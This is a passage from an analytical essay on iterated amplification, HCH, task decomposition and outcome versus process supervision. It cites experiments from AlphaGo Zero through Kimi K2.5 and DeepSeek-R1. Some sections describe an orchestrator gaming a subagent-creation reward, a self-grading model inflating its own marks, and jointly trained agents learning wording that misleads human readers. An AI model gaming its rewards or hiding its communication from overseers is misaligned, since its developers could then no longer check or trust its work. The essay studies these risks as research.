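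Such a large saving is possible only if the model finds a much shorter way to reach the same answers. Hubinger thinks amplification needs significant compression of this kind to be competitive in training. AlphaGo Zero gives an idea of how well compression can work. After 40 days of training, its network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network had learned a great deal from search, since this rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion. But it was still far weaker than AlphaGo Zero with search, which was rated 5,185.

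### Errors and voting

More calls also create more opportunities for mistakes. If each of the 15,625 calls at the lowest level has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁵⁶²⁵, or about 1.6 in ten million, so a large tree cannot depend on every call being right. The final answer may still be right, because a wrong answer low in the tree may not affect it, and a person combining answers may notice that one looks odd.

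Repetition helps a great deal if the errors are independent. Suppose the system asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. Tripling the computation in this way raises the chance that all 15,625 answers are right to about 95%.

Voting can also stop errors from building up between rounds of distillation. Suppose the model gets each of five subanswers wrong with probability *ε*, the person combining them makes a mistake with the same probability, and any one of these errors makes the amplified answer wrong. The amplified answer is then wrong about 6*ε* of the time, and a majority of three independent attempts is wrong about 3 × (6*ε*)² = 108*ε*² of the time. This is less than *ε* when *ε* is below about 1%, so a model that starts below that rate can become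 more reliable with each round, while one that starts above it becomes less reliable. Imperfect distillation would add its own errors, so the starting error rate would have to be lower still.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on a much longer task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Leading language models at the time could reliably solve the puzzle with no more than five or six disks. MAKER asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time, telling it the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, MAKER sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, discarding any that were too long or in the wrong format.

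If each answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, then requiring a lead of *k* votes gives the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.999, a 95% chance of finishing without a mistake requires a lead of two votes for a thousand steps, three for a million and five for a trillion. The total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. But the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves each call has to make, so the method depends on very small steps.

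This is good evidence that a decomposed system can use extra computation to become more reliable, though the puzzle suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues gave every call a correct strategy, so they tested whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one. Each step also had one correct answer, which made votes easy to compare. If three copies of the model estimated the cost of a tunnel, they would probably give three different figures, and someone would have to decide how close figures must be to count as agreeing.

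Errors were not fully independent either. Some moves were much harder for the model than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. In amplification, shared errors could be worse, because all the copies have learned to divide questions from the same person. If that person always forgets maintenance costs, voting among the copies will not correct the omission.

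### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained two models for each of their five algorithmic tasks, one by amplification and the other on the correct answers. In these tasks, *H* was a program. Both models started with small problems and moved up to larger ones, of size 64 at most.

| Task | Question | How *H* divides it | Queries to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* rearrangements? | Apply half of them, then half again, and one more if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
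| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing a point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |
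| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Amplification learned all five tasks, with "at worst a modest slowdown" in the number of training steps. It needed about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers. Each answer took three to ten calls to both the model *X* and the imitation of the human, *H′*. The researchers trained on each answer about ten times, so producing an answer took roughly as much computation as learning from it.

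The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed at most 24,000 queries to *H*. This supports the reply to Sutton, who wants methods that do not depend on ever more human input, because the part that stood in for the human stayed small as computation grew. But the queries were easy to learn from because a simple program produced them. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more queries, and said that the experiments did not show whether people can divide such tasks well.

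Permutation powering shows how the training works. A permutation *σ* rearranges a set of items, and *σᵏ*(*x*) is where item *x* ends up after *k* rearrangements. *H* can look up a single step, *σ*(*x*), and uses two rules for the rest:

- *σ*²ᵏ(*x*) = *σᵏ*(*σᵏ*(*x*))
- *σ*²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = *σ*(*σᵏ*(*σᵏ*(*x*)))

For example, suppose *σ* moves the numbers 1 to 8 around the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 7 → 2 → 4 → 6 → 8 → 1. To find *σ*¹³(1), *H* asks *X* for *σ*⁶(1), which is 6. *H* then asks for *σ*⁶(6), which is 2, and looks up *σ*(2), which is 4. *X* must already be able to compute six steps, which it learned from questions about three steps. *H* could find the answer for two or three steps without *X*, so *X* learned those first. It learned powers from 4 to 7 next, and so on up to 63.

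### What the trained model keeps

*X* does not have to use these two rules once it has learned the task. It could learn that the cycle above returns to its starting point after eight steps, so 13 steps have the same effect as five. It would then reach the same answer by a method that *H* never showed it. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

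The decomposition does not prevent a larger model from using any better way it finds to reach the same answers. This is the strongest part of the reply, but it applies only to how the model reaches its answers, not to which answers it learns to give.

Dropping the decomposition can also make a model less accurate on problems longer than those it trained on. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Sutton's preference for general methods and asked where the argument fails. They trained language models on the same worked solutions in two ways. One model could read everything written so far, while the other solved each subproblem in a separate context and passed back only the answer. On problems like those in training, the first model needed more examples but caught up. On modestly longer problems, its accuracy collapsed, while the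 second model stayed accurate. A model that sees everything can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in training.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, found a similar difference when they trained small models to reproduce the search of an exact solver for Go on a 4×4 board. When the searches were longer than those in training, the model with separate contexts reproduced 38.5% of them correctly and the ordinary model 1%. The researchers chose the decomposition in both studies, so human-chosen structure outperformed a more general learner trained on the same data. The models were small, and the advantage might disappear at larger scales. Still, a model trained by amplification loses the benefit of separate contexts when it learns to answer in one piece.

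### HCH as an upper limit

In both expert iteration and amplification, the expert limits what the apprentice can learn in each round, and the next expert raises that limit. The search in AlphaGo Zero keeps checking its moves against who wins, so more computation should make the program better at winning. But in amplification, more rounds, more data and a larger model only bring the system closer to HCH, including any mistakes HCH would make.

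Silver and colleagues warned that learning from human experts may "impose a ceiling" on performance. To test this, they trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human experts' moves. It predicted these moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. *H′* resembles the network that learned from people, because it predicts the subquestions a person would ask.

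A defender can reply that HCH is much more capable than one person. Somebody who forgets about flooding can still ask, "What risks have I left out?", and hundreds of copies can work on that question from different directions. The limit is what an enormous number of people could work out if each had only a short time and they could communicate only through questions and answers, and nobody knows how high that limit is. Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, wrote that finding a procedure that reliably makes a system more capable in this way looked less tractable than the other research problems he had described.

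The person's choices also determine how quickly the model approaches HCH. In permutation powering, halving the exponent takes the model from two steps to 63 in five stages. If *H* had instead asked for *σᵏ*⁻¹(*x*) and then looked up one more step, the model would have had to learn the powers one after another, in 62 stages. Both decompositions give correct answers, but the first needs far fewer stages because whoever wrote it knew a good algorithm.

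### What a tree of people could decide in principle

Complexity theory gives a partial answer to how capable HCH could be. It classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem, *n*:

- **P:** problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps.
- **PSPACE:** problems that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.
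- **EXP:** problems that it can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.
- **R:** all yes-or-no problems that any algorithm can solve.

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, assumed that a human can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that the human can consult the model freely, and that training produces an optimal model. He asked which problems the model would always answer correctly if the human followed the best strategy. For a version of HCH whose members exchange only short messages, he proved that these problems include all of PSPACE. In a later post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), he extended the result to EXP. If the messages can contain pointers to texts of any length, HCH can solve every problem in R.

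The proof for EXP has people simulate a computer one step at a time. To find the machine's state after step *i*, a person asks for its state after step *i* − 1 and the contents of the nearby memory cells, then works out the answer from these. Nobody has to hold the whole computation in mind, and step numbers are short enough to write down even when there are exponentially many steps.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. One commenter noted that real people cannot solve everything in P, since nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together. Another argued that if no physical machine can solve such hard problems efficiently, nobody can build the optimal model, and arguments about what it would do may not apply to real systems. The tree is also impractically large. Each step back more than doubles the number of questions, so acting out even a hundred steps this way would take more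 than 10³⁰ calls unless the people could reuse one another's answers.

Depth is also a problem. In their paper on long-horizon reasoning, Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for language models that can call themselves. With a context of polynomial length and unlimited depth, such a model can solve any problem in EXP, but it may need exponentially many levels. With a fixed number of levels, it can solve only problems in PSPACE, and a single model can solve those too if it keeps summarising its work. Distillation adds one level per round, so it could take exponentially many rounds to reach the full power of HCH.

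The results show that dividing questions does not in itself put a low limit on what HCH can do, so any low limit would come from the strategies people actually use. The proof relies on people following a program without using their own judgement. That program could be a general search or learning algorithm of the kind Sutton recommends. But Hubinger's hope for the safety of HCH was that all the optimisation would come from the people in the tree, whose behaviour developers can control. If they are carrying out some other algorithm, the system gains that algorithm's abilities and its risks.

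### The effect on premise 3

The reply is strongest against the version of premise 3 that predicts a widening gap. Sutton expects methods built on human knowledge to fall further behind because they make poor use of extra computation. Amplification can make good use of it, through more calls, more votes and larger models, while the need for human input grows much more slowly. The number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the task. The reply holds only while the model is well below HCH. Close to that limit, each further improvement would take more computation than the last, and a rival method without the same limit would get further and further ahead.

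People who make this reply more or less concede that amplification still has a constant overhead. In 2018, amplification took about twice the computation per question, and repeated votes would add to that. Making distillation safe might add far more overhead than either. Ofer, a commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, expected that developers would need a restricted kind of learning they could trust, and that unrestricted learning would far outperform it. He gave only a 30% chance that a team could build an aligned system by amplification within ten times the time it would need for an unaligned one, though he knew of no strong evidence either way.

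Even if amplification scales with computation, HCH remains its upper limit. More computation can bring a model closer to HCH, but it cannot improve the subquestions that define HCH. A critic who thinks those subquestions would leave out something essential can accept the whole comparison with AlphaGo Zero and still expect amplification to lose to less structured methods.

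## Fixed and learned ways of dividing a task

Premise 2, that iterated amplification builds in human knowledge, depends on how much of the structure has to come from people. A designer could write one template for every task, or a model could try out its own divisions and keep those that lead to good results. There are several possibilities in between:

| Who divides the task | Who supplies the structure | What trains the division | What improves with computation |
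|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed template | The designer, once for all tasks | Nothing | The answers to the parts |
| A person, case by case | That person, for each question | Nothing, apart from the person's own experience | The answers to the parts |
| A model that imitates people (*H′*) | People, through their examples | Matching people's choices | The answers to the parts, and how closely the model imitates people |
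| A model whose choices people judge | The model, within what people approve | Human approval | The answers to the parts, and the search for divisions people approve |
| A model trained on final results | Mostly the model | Outcome supervision | The answers to the parts and the divisions themselves |

Premise 2 applies to the original proposal, which used a person and *H′*. It applies less if people only judge a model's choices, and hardly at all if training on final results determines how the task is divided.

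### A fixed template for summarising books

The largest early trial of a fixed template came from OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), including Christiano, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. They described the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

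A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, at chapter ends or blank lines where possible. The model summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and the model summarised each group, repeating until one summary of the whole book remained. The model's input could also include earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context from the story so far.

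People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries that the model had written. The researchers used these comparisons for reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. People judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, so they did not have to read the whole book. Without this division of the task, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

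For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model-written ones from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human-written ones.

Some of the mistakes came directly from the template. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mysteries, where an early detail becomes important only later, and with feelings that build through details too small to appear in a chapter summary. Mistakes also accumulated as the model summarized its own summaries, so summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step.

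A larger model wrote better summaries, but training could not change where the program cut the book. Training on the upper levels brought little benefit. A model trained only on the opening passages and their joint summary did about as well as models trained on whole books.

Later models have removed the original reason for this template. Two hundred passages of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens, and *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives GPT-5's input limit as 272,000. This is a small example of the bitter lesson, since the designers had worked around a limit that later systems did not have. But a model that can read a long text does not necessarily use all of it well. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 scored 44% on questions that depended on almost every line of a 131,000-token text. It scored 0.1% on questions that required comparing pairs of entries, even though that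 text was only 32,000 tokens long. Dividing long texts can therefore still help, even though the model no longer needs a program to cut them up.

### People who choose and people who judge

Wu and colleagues split the work into two functions. One decides whether a task needs dividing and, if so, names the next subtask. The other answers the task once the subanswers are ready. In the book project, a program handled the first function and the model handled the second, but the researchers noted that a model could learn both.

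In amplification, a person performs the first function and can ask about flooding when a transit design is for a coastal city.

A person's way of dividing a task does not have to contain much knowledge of the subject. In the shortest-path task from the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had *H* find the first step of a route as follows:

1. Ask the model *X* for its best guess at the first step.
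2. Get an alternative, either by asking *X* again or by picking a random neighbouring point.
3. Check that both are real neighbours of the starting point.
4. Ask *X* for the distances from both, and keep the closer one.

This procedure tries alternatives and keeps the better one, much like the general search methods that Sutton recommends, and it contains no knowledge of any particular map. Premise 2 is a weaker objection to amplification if people supply procedures like this than if they supply a list of the considerations that matter in transit planning.

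With more training, *H′* imitates the person's choices more closely, including any habit of forgetting certain questions.

If a model proposes how to divide a task and people only judge the proposals, they no longer have to think of every subquestion themselves. A planner who would never have asked about flooding may see at once that the question matters. The divisions are then limited to what people can recognise as useful, which is probably a good deal more than they can think of.

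Judging may also make better use of people's time than writing. Wu and colleagues found that comparing two summaries took a third as long as writing one. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries. These results were for summaries of short passages, which a reader can check against the text. Subquestions are harder to judge because their value depends on answers that nobody has yet.

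### Models that divide their own input

Zhang and colleagues let a model decide how to divide a long text. In a recursive language model, the text stays in a programming environment outside the model. The model first receives only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces, if necessary thousands of times in a loop. The environment stores the results, and the model can change its approach in response to them.

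In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, handled the pieces. With a maximum depth of 0, GPT-5 could write code but not call other models. With a maximum depth of 1, it could call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it called could divide their own pieces further.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
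| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Questions that depend on almost every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the code and document questions, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model, since depth 0 did almost as well as greater depths. Some of these inputs were also too long for GPT-5 to read by itself. Calls to other models mattered more for questions that depended on most of the text, especially questions about pairs.

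Greater depth can reduce accuracy. When the open model Qwen3-Coder wrote the code, its score on questions that depended on almost every line fell from 48% at depth 1 to 26% at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attributed the drop to the model's frequent coding errors, which spread to the calls below. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reproduced the method with two other open models. Depth 1 improved accuracy on complex tasks, but depth 2 reduced it, and in one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

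Nobody had trained GPT-5 to divide texts in this way, so its choices probably came from the human writing and code in its training data. Hints from the researchers on how to divide problems also improved the results. On a set of hard reasoning problems with parts that depend on one another, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints. Without hints, the recursive version did worse than GPT-5.2 alone on mathematics, at 5.6% against 26.0%.

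This is evidence that human-structured decomposition can still help a strong model, though it does not show that the hints would stay useful as models improve.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models can learn to divide tasks better. They trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one working recursively, and its scores rose by a median of 28% on four tasks unrelated to the examples. In another experiment, they trained a small model using only verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer. Training on texts of 64,000 tokens also improved the model's performance on texts of a million.

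### Training the division on results

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model divides a task when it is trained on outcomes, using a simple number puzzle. The model must combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, 1, 4, 6 and 8 make 10 as (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). While searching for a solution, the model can start several copies of itself, give each a different part of the search, and continue when they return their results.

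The small model first imitated 500,000 examples from a hand-written solver that chose which parts of the search to hand over. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.4%, and the average number of copies from 6.1 to 8.2. A similarly trained model that searched in a single sequence reached 60.0%.

Reinforcement learning taught the model to use more computation, but not to make better choices with the same amount. Pan and colleagues tested this by making the model use ten copies both before and after reinforcement learning, and accuracy barely changed, from 83.2% to 83.3%. In this puzzle, a model that imitated a hand-written way of dividing the search did just as well as the reinforcement-trained model once it had enough copies.

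Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has applied outcome training to a much larger model. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "agent swarm" in which an orchestrator model divides a task among subagents that can search the web and use other tools. According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls without predefined roles or a hand-written workflow.

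Only the orchestrator learns during this stage of training. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, partly because it is hard to tell from a final result how well each of them worked. Suppose there are ten subagents, each independently fails 5% of the time, and one failure spoils the answer. The answer will be wrong about 40% of the time, but in those cases almost nine of the ten subagents, on average, will have done their job correctly, so penalizing all ten would mostly penalize good work.

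The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance reward measures how good the final result is. When the Kimi team used this reward alone, the orchestrator could end up doing everything itself, which the team calls "serial collapse". The orchestrator therefore also gets the parallel reward for creating subagents. It can exploit this by creating many subagents with no useful work to do, so it gets the finish reward when subagents complete their subtasks. During training, the team gradually reduced the weights on these two added rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, leaving only the performance reward.

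The team also limited the time a task could take, measured at each stage as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31. Splitting the longest job into two 15-step jobs reduces this to 16, while splitting the 10-step job has no effect. The limit encourages the orchestrator to divide tasks in ways that save time.

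On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many pieces of information, it scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7%, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Dividing the task probably helped less than these comparisons suggest. A single agent achieved most of the improvement on BrowseComp, scoring 74.9%, when it could discard its accumulated history after running out of room.

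Using more subagents does not guarantee a better division either. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct subagents, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

The Kimi experiments show that a developer can train a large model to choose its own way of dividing a task. But they compare the swarm with a single agent, not with divisions that people chose, so they give little direct support to the claim that learned decomposition beats human-structured decomposition. People also influenced what the orchestrator learned by writing practice tasks that were hard to finish in one sequence and designing the temporary rewards that first got it to divide work.

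### Teaching models to delegate

*Trained Agentic Context Management*, from later in 2026, also found that models need help learning to delegate. Untrained models generally made poor use of its delegation system, and the paper argues that neither ordinary training on text nor the usual training for agents teaches the skill. It considers reinforcement learning but finds it unclear what reward a subagent should receive. In the trees it describes, each agent above the lowest level passes on half of its range, so the model learns a scheme much like a designer's template.

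*SearchSwarm* (2026) trained a model to imitate examples of models doing research under the guidance of a harness, the software and instructions around a model. The researchers kept the main agent's work as training examples only if its final answer was correct.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and its subagents together. The main agent's reward depends only on the final answer, while a separate judge rates each subagent's report without seeing that answer or whether it was correct. A subagent whose report helped is not penalized when the team fails, and one whose report did harm is not rewarded when the team succeeds. This addresses the problem of shared blame that led the Kimi team to keep its subagents fixed, but it also adds a rating of intermediate steps to a system otherwise trained on outcomes.

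*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) gives a reason why such judgements may be necessary. A program can often check a final answer, but rarely the subtasks a model invents along the way. Even if the model solves every subtask, it may have chosen the wrong ones. The researchers trained the model to write its own marking criteria for subtasks and gave the choice of subtasks a separate reward. That reward helped when the subtasks depended on one another, but made little difference when they were almost independent. The researchers did not train the criteria on success at the task. If they had, the model could have learned to give itself higher marks without improving, since it both wrote the criteria and did the work.

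Some developers still specify the division themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha, 2026) uses a fixed list of subtasks to split the reward, so that the model can learn which skill caused a success or failure. Terzolo and colleagues argue that a single score loses this information, especially when feedback is rare and slow. In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), a leading model hands easy subtasks to a small one that runs on the user's own hardware. Gu and Lin trained neither model, and most of the savings came from a short written instruction to keep the main coding work with the stronger model.

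### The dilemma about what trains the division

A defender of amplification could answer premise 2 by letting the model learn how to divide questions, but it is hard to decide what the model should learn from. Training on outcomes removes most of the human structure, but it requires a way to measure outcomes, and amplification was meant for tasks that lack one. Training on human approval avoids this requirement, but the model can then learn only divisions that people recognise as good.

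The dilemma causes little trouble for a program with automatic tests. Suppose a transit agency wants software to calculate fares. A model could divide the work in 20 ways, write 20 programs and learn from those that pass the tests. Nobody would need to approve the divisions, even the strange ones. But the same tests could train a model that never divides the task, so the developer has no need for amplification. People's judgement matters only for what the tests leave out, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code.

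Choosing between two transit designs is much harder. Kimi's orchestrator learned from many attempts with quick results, while a transit system takes ten years to produce one result. Developers could ask planners to rate the model's final recommendation, then use those ratings to train how it divides the task. This has the form of outcome supervision, but the outcome is human approval. If recommendations that mention flooding get lower ratings because they are less welcome, the model could learn to stop asking about flooding. That would combine the disadvantages of both approaches, since people would no longer check the subquestions and there would still be no measure of whether the design was good.

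If planners were asked to approve the subquestions directly, they could notice such an omission more easily. They could also approve a question about flooding that they had not thought of themselves. But they might reject a useful question because its purpose was not obvious, and the model might learn to produce lists that merely look thorough.

Another possibility is to train a model to divide tasks whose results a program can check, and then use it on transit designs. Zhang and colleagues' results give this some support, since training on one set of tasks improved performance on unrelated ones, but all of those tasks had checkable answers. A model could learn from such tasks to look for missing information or to examine parts of a document separately, but not how to weigh disruption to one neighbourhood against a shorter journey for another.

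The transit question also includes the construction costs of comparable projects, which developers could check against records, and how much people value the present compared with the future, which they couldn't settle from records. Developers could therefore use outcomes to train a model to divide the cost question, and rely on human judgement for the value question and for combining the answers.

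This mixed approach seems the best reply to premise 2. It limits human structure to where people express what they want, and lets the model learn how to find facts. The top of the tree would still depend on people, who would have to recognise that flooding belongs there. Its parts would also affect one another, since construction costs depend on the route and the route affects how many people travel. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* suggests that the choice of subtasks matters most when the parts affect one another in this way.

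### Whether people can still read the subquestions

Human-structured decomposition has the advantage that people can follow it. In the book project, a reader who doubted a fact in the final summary could often trace it down the tree to the original passage. Learned decomposition might lose this advantage, because outcome training rewards a division for working, whether or not anyone understands it.

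So far, most of these systems divide work in ordinary language or code. Kimi's orchestrator gives its subagents roles such as "Physics Researcher" and "Fact Checker". Keeping the subagents fixed probably helps keep the instructions readable, since the subagents cannot learn a private code, so the orchestrator has to write instructions they already understand. If both roles learn together, they could settle on wording that works for them but misleads a human reader. The separate judge in *From Delegation to Coordination* might discourage such wording in the subagents' reports, but it does not rate the main agent's instructions.

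In other systems, the parts do not communicate in words. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) connects a language model to a subagent that chooses moves and does not use language. A learned component turns the subagent's internal state into numbers that the language model can process alongside text. The language model and this component are trained together, based on the final result. Someone reading the transcript could follow the language model's words, but not the information it received from the subagent.

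Ought hoped that a system could keep itself readable. One part would propose changes and give reasons for them, and another would reject any change that improved the overall score by making the components' roles less clear. Ought admitted that this would work only for individual systems, and that it assumed a fairly clear line between components with a role of their own and those without one.

Even readable subquestions can be hard to check. The pointless subtasks that Kimi's finish reward was meant to prevent might look reasonable one at a time. Someone reading a list of sensible questions about a transit design would have to notice without prompting that flooding is missing. There may also be too much to read. Checking 1,500 tool calls at one minute each would take 25 hours.

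## Hand-structured reasoning and models trained on outcomes since 2024

In 2022 and 2023, researchers improved language models' reasoning largely by structuring it themselves. They wrote prompts that showed a model how to divide a problem, built programs that searched through its partial solutions, and paid people to mark its individual steps. From September 2024, models trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers overtook these systems. This looks more like a new case of the bitter lesson than any other development in AI since Sutton's essay.

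### Prompts that divide a problem

The hand-built methods started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model imitates them by writing out its reasoning before it answers. This often fails when the new problem is harder than the examples. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to fix this with two stages of prompting. In the first, the prompt contains examples of problems divided into subproblems, and the model divides a new problem in the same way. In the second, the model solves the subproblems in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far. Suppose the problem is how many apples Elsa and Anna have together, when Elsa has five and Anna has two more. The first subproblem is how many Anna has. The model answers seven and uses that to reach 12.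 Neither stage involves training.

SCAN tests whether a model can translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands that needed longer sequences than usual, the method scored 99.7%, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. On grade-school mathematics it barely helped, scoring 62.39% against 60.87%, although the gain was larger on problems with at least five steps.

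Zhou and colleagues attributed the difference to how easy it is to find the right division, which is fairly obvious in SCAN. In mathematics, once a person wrote the division by hand, the model could solve almost every problem it had previously failed. The prompts also transferred badly between subjects. Examples of dividing word problems did not teach a model how to divide a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone had to write a new prompt. This is the weakness Sutton describes, since each new kind of task needed more human insight. But the results also show that a person's choice of subquestions helped the models of 2022 a great deal, and iterated amplification would have supplied that choice in training.

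Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, added search. The model proposes several possible next steps, called "thoughts", and judges how promising each one is. An ordinary search program then decides which to continue and when to go back. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) illustrates the method with the Game of 24, a number puzzle like the one Pan and colleagues used, but with the target always 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It can then use 10 − 4 to get 6, and 6 × 4 to get 24. If a step leaves numbers that look hopeless, the program tries another. GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts.

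The search uses a lot of computation on each question, and in that respect the method followed Sutton's advice. But researchers supplied the structure, deciding anew for each task what counts as a step, how many steps to propose and how the model should judge them.

### Grading each step

Other researchers trained a second model to judge the first model's reasoning. A step grader, which the papers call a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. An outcome grader learns only to predict whether the final answer is right.

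Uesato and colleagues trained both kinds of grader in their 2022 study of word problems. For the step grader, people marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The system wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and used a grader's scores to choose an answer. With a model trained on human-written solutions, the error rate was 14.1% using the step grader and 14.8% using the outcome grader. The outcome grader's scores for individual steps also agreed better with people's marks than with the outcomes it had been trained to predict. It had apparently learned to recognise bad steps because they usually lead to wrong answers.

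Process supervision beat outcome supervision more clearly a year later. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, used models based on GPT-4 and tested them on MATH, a much harder set of problems. The team collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. Their grader scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single doubtful step lowers the score sharply. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of about 0.82, while nine at 99% and one at 30% give 0.27.

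When the step grader chose among many sampled solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the MATH test problems. On recent school and competition exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for a majority vote. Its lead on MATH grew as the number of sampled solutions increased, so in this experiment the method with more human input made better use of extra computation.

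The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small graders on identical solutions, with labels from the large step grader instead of people. The graders trained on step-by-step labels still performed better. Throughout the study, the graders only chose among solutions from a fixed model. The researchers deliberately left out the next stage, training the model itself on the grader's scores.

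### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article, reports that the model scored 74% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad. At an OpenAI forum event, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three of the model's researchers described how o1 uses reinforcement learning to develop skills such as breaking problems into smaller steps and correcting its own errors. OpenAI did not publish enough detail for others to tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding outcomes alone.

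The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account. It released its R1 model in January 2025, and the journal *Nature* published the paper that September. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason from outcomes without first studying any worked solutions collected for the purpose. DeepSeek started with a large language model that had learned only to predict text. A short instruction told it to write its reasoning first and then its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. Training then repeated four steps:

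1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program gave each answer a reward. In mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it ran the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format.
3. For each answer *i*, the program compared the reward *r*ᵢ with the rewards of the whole group: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
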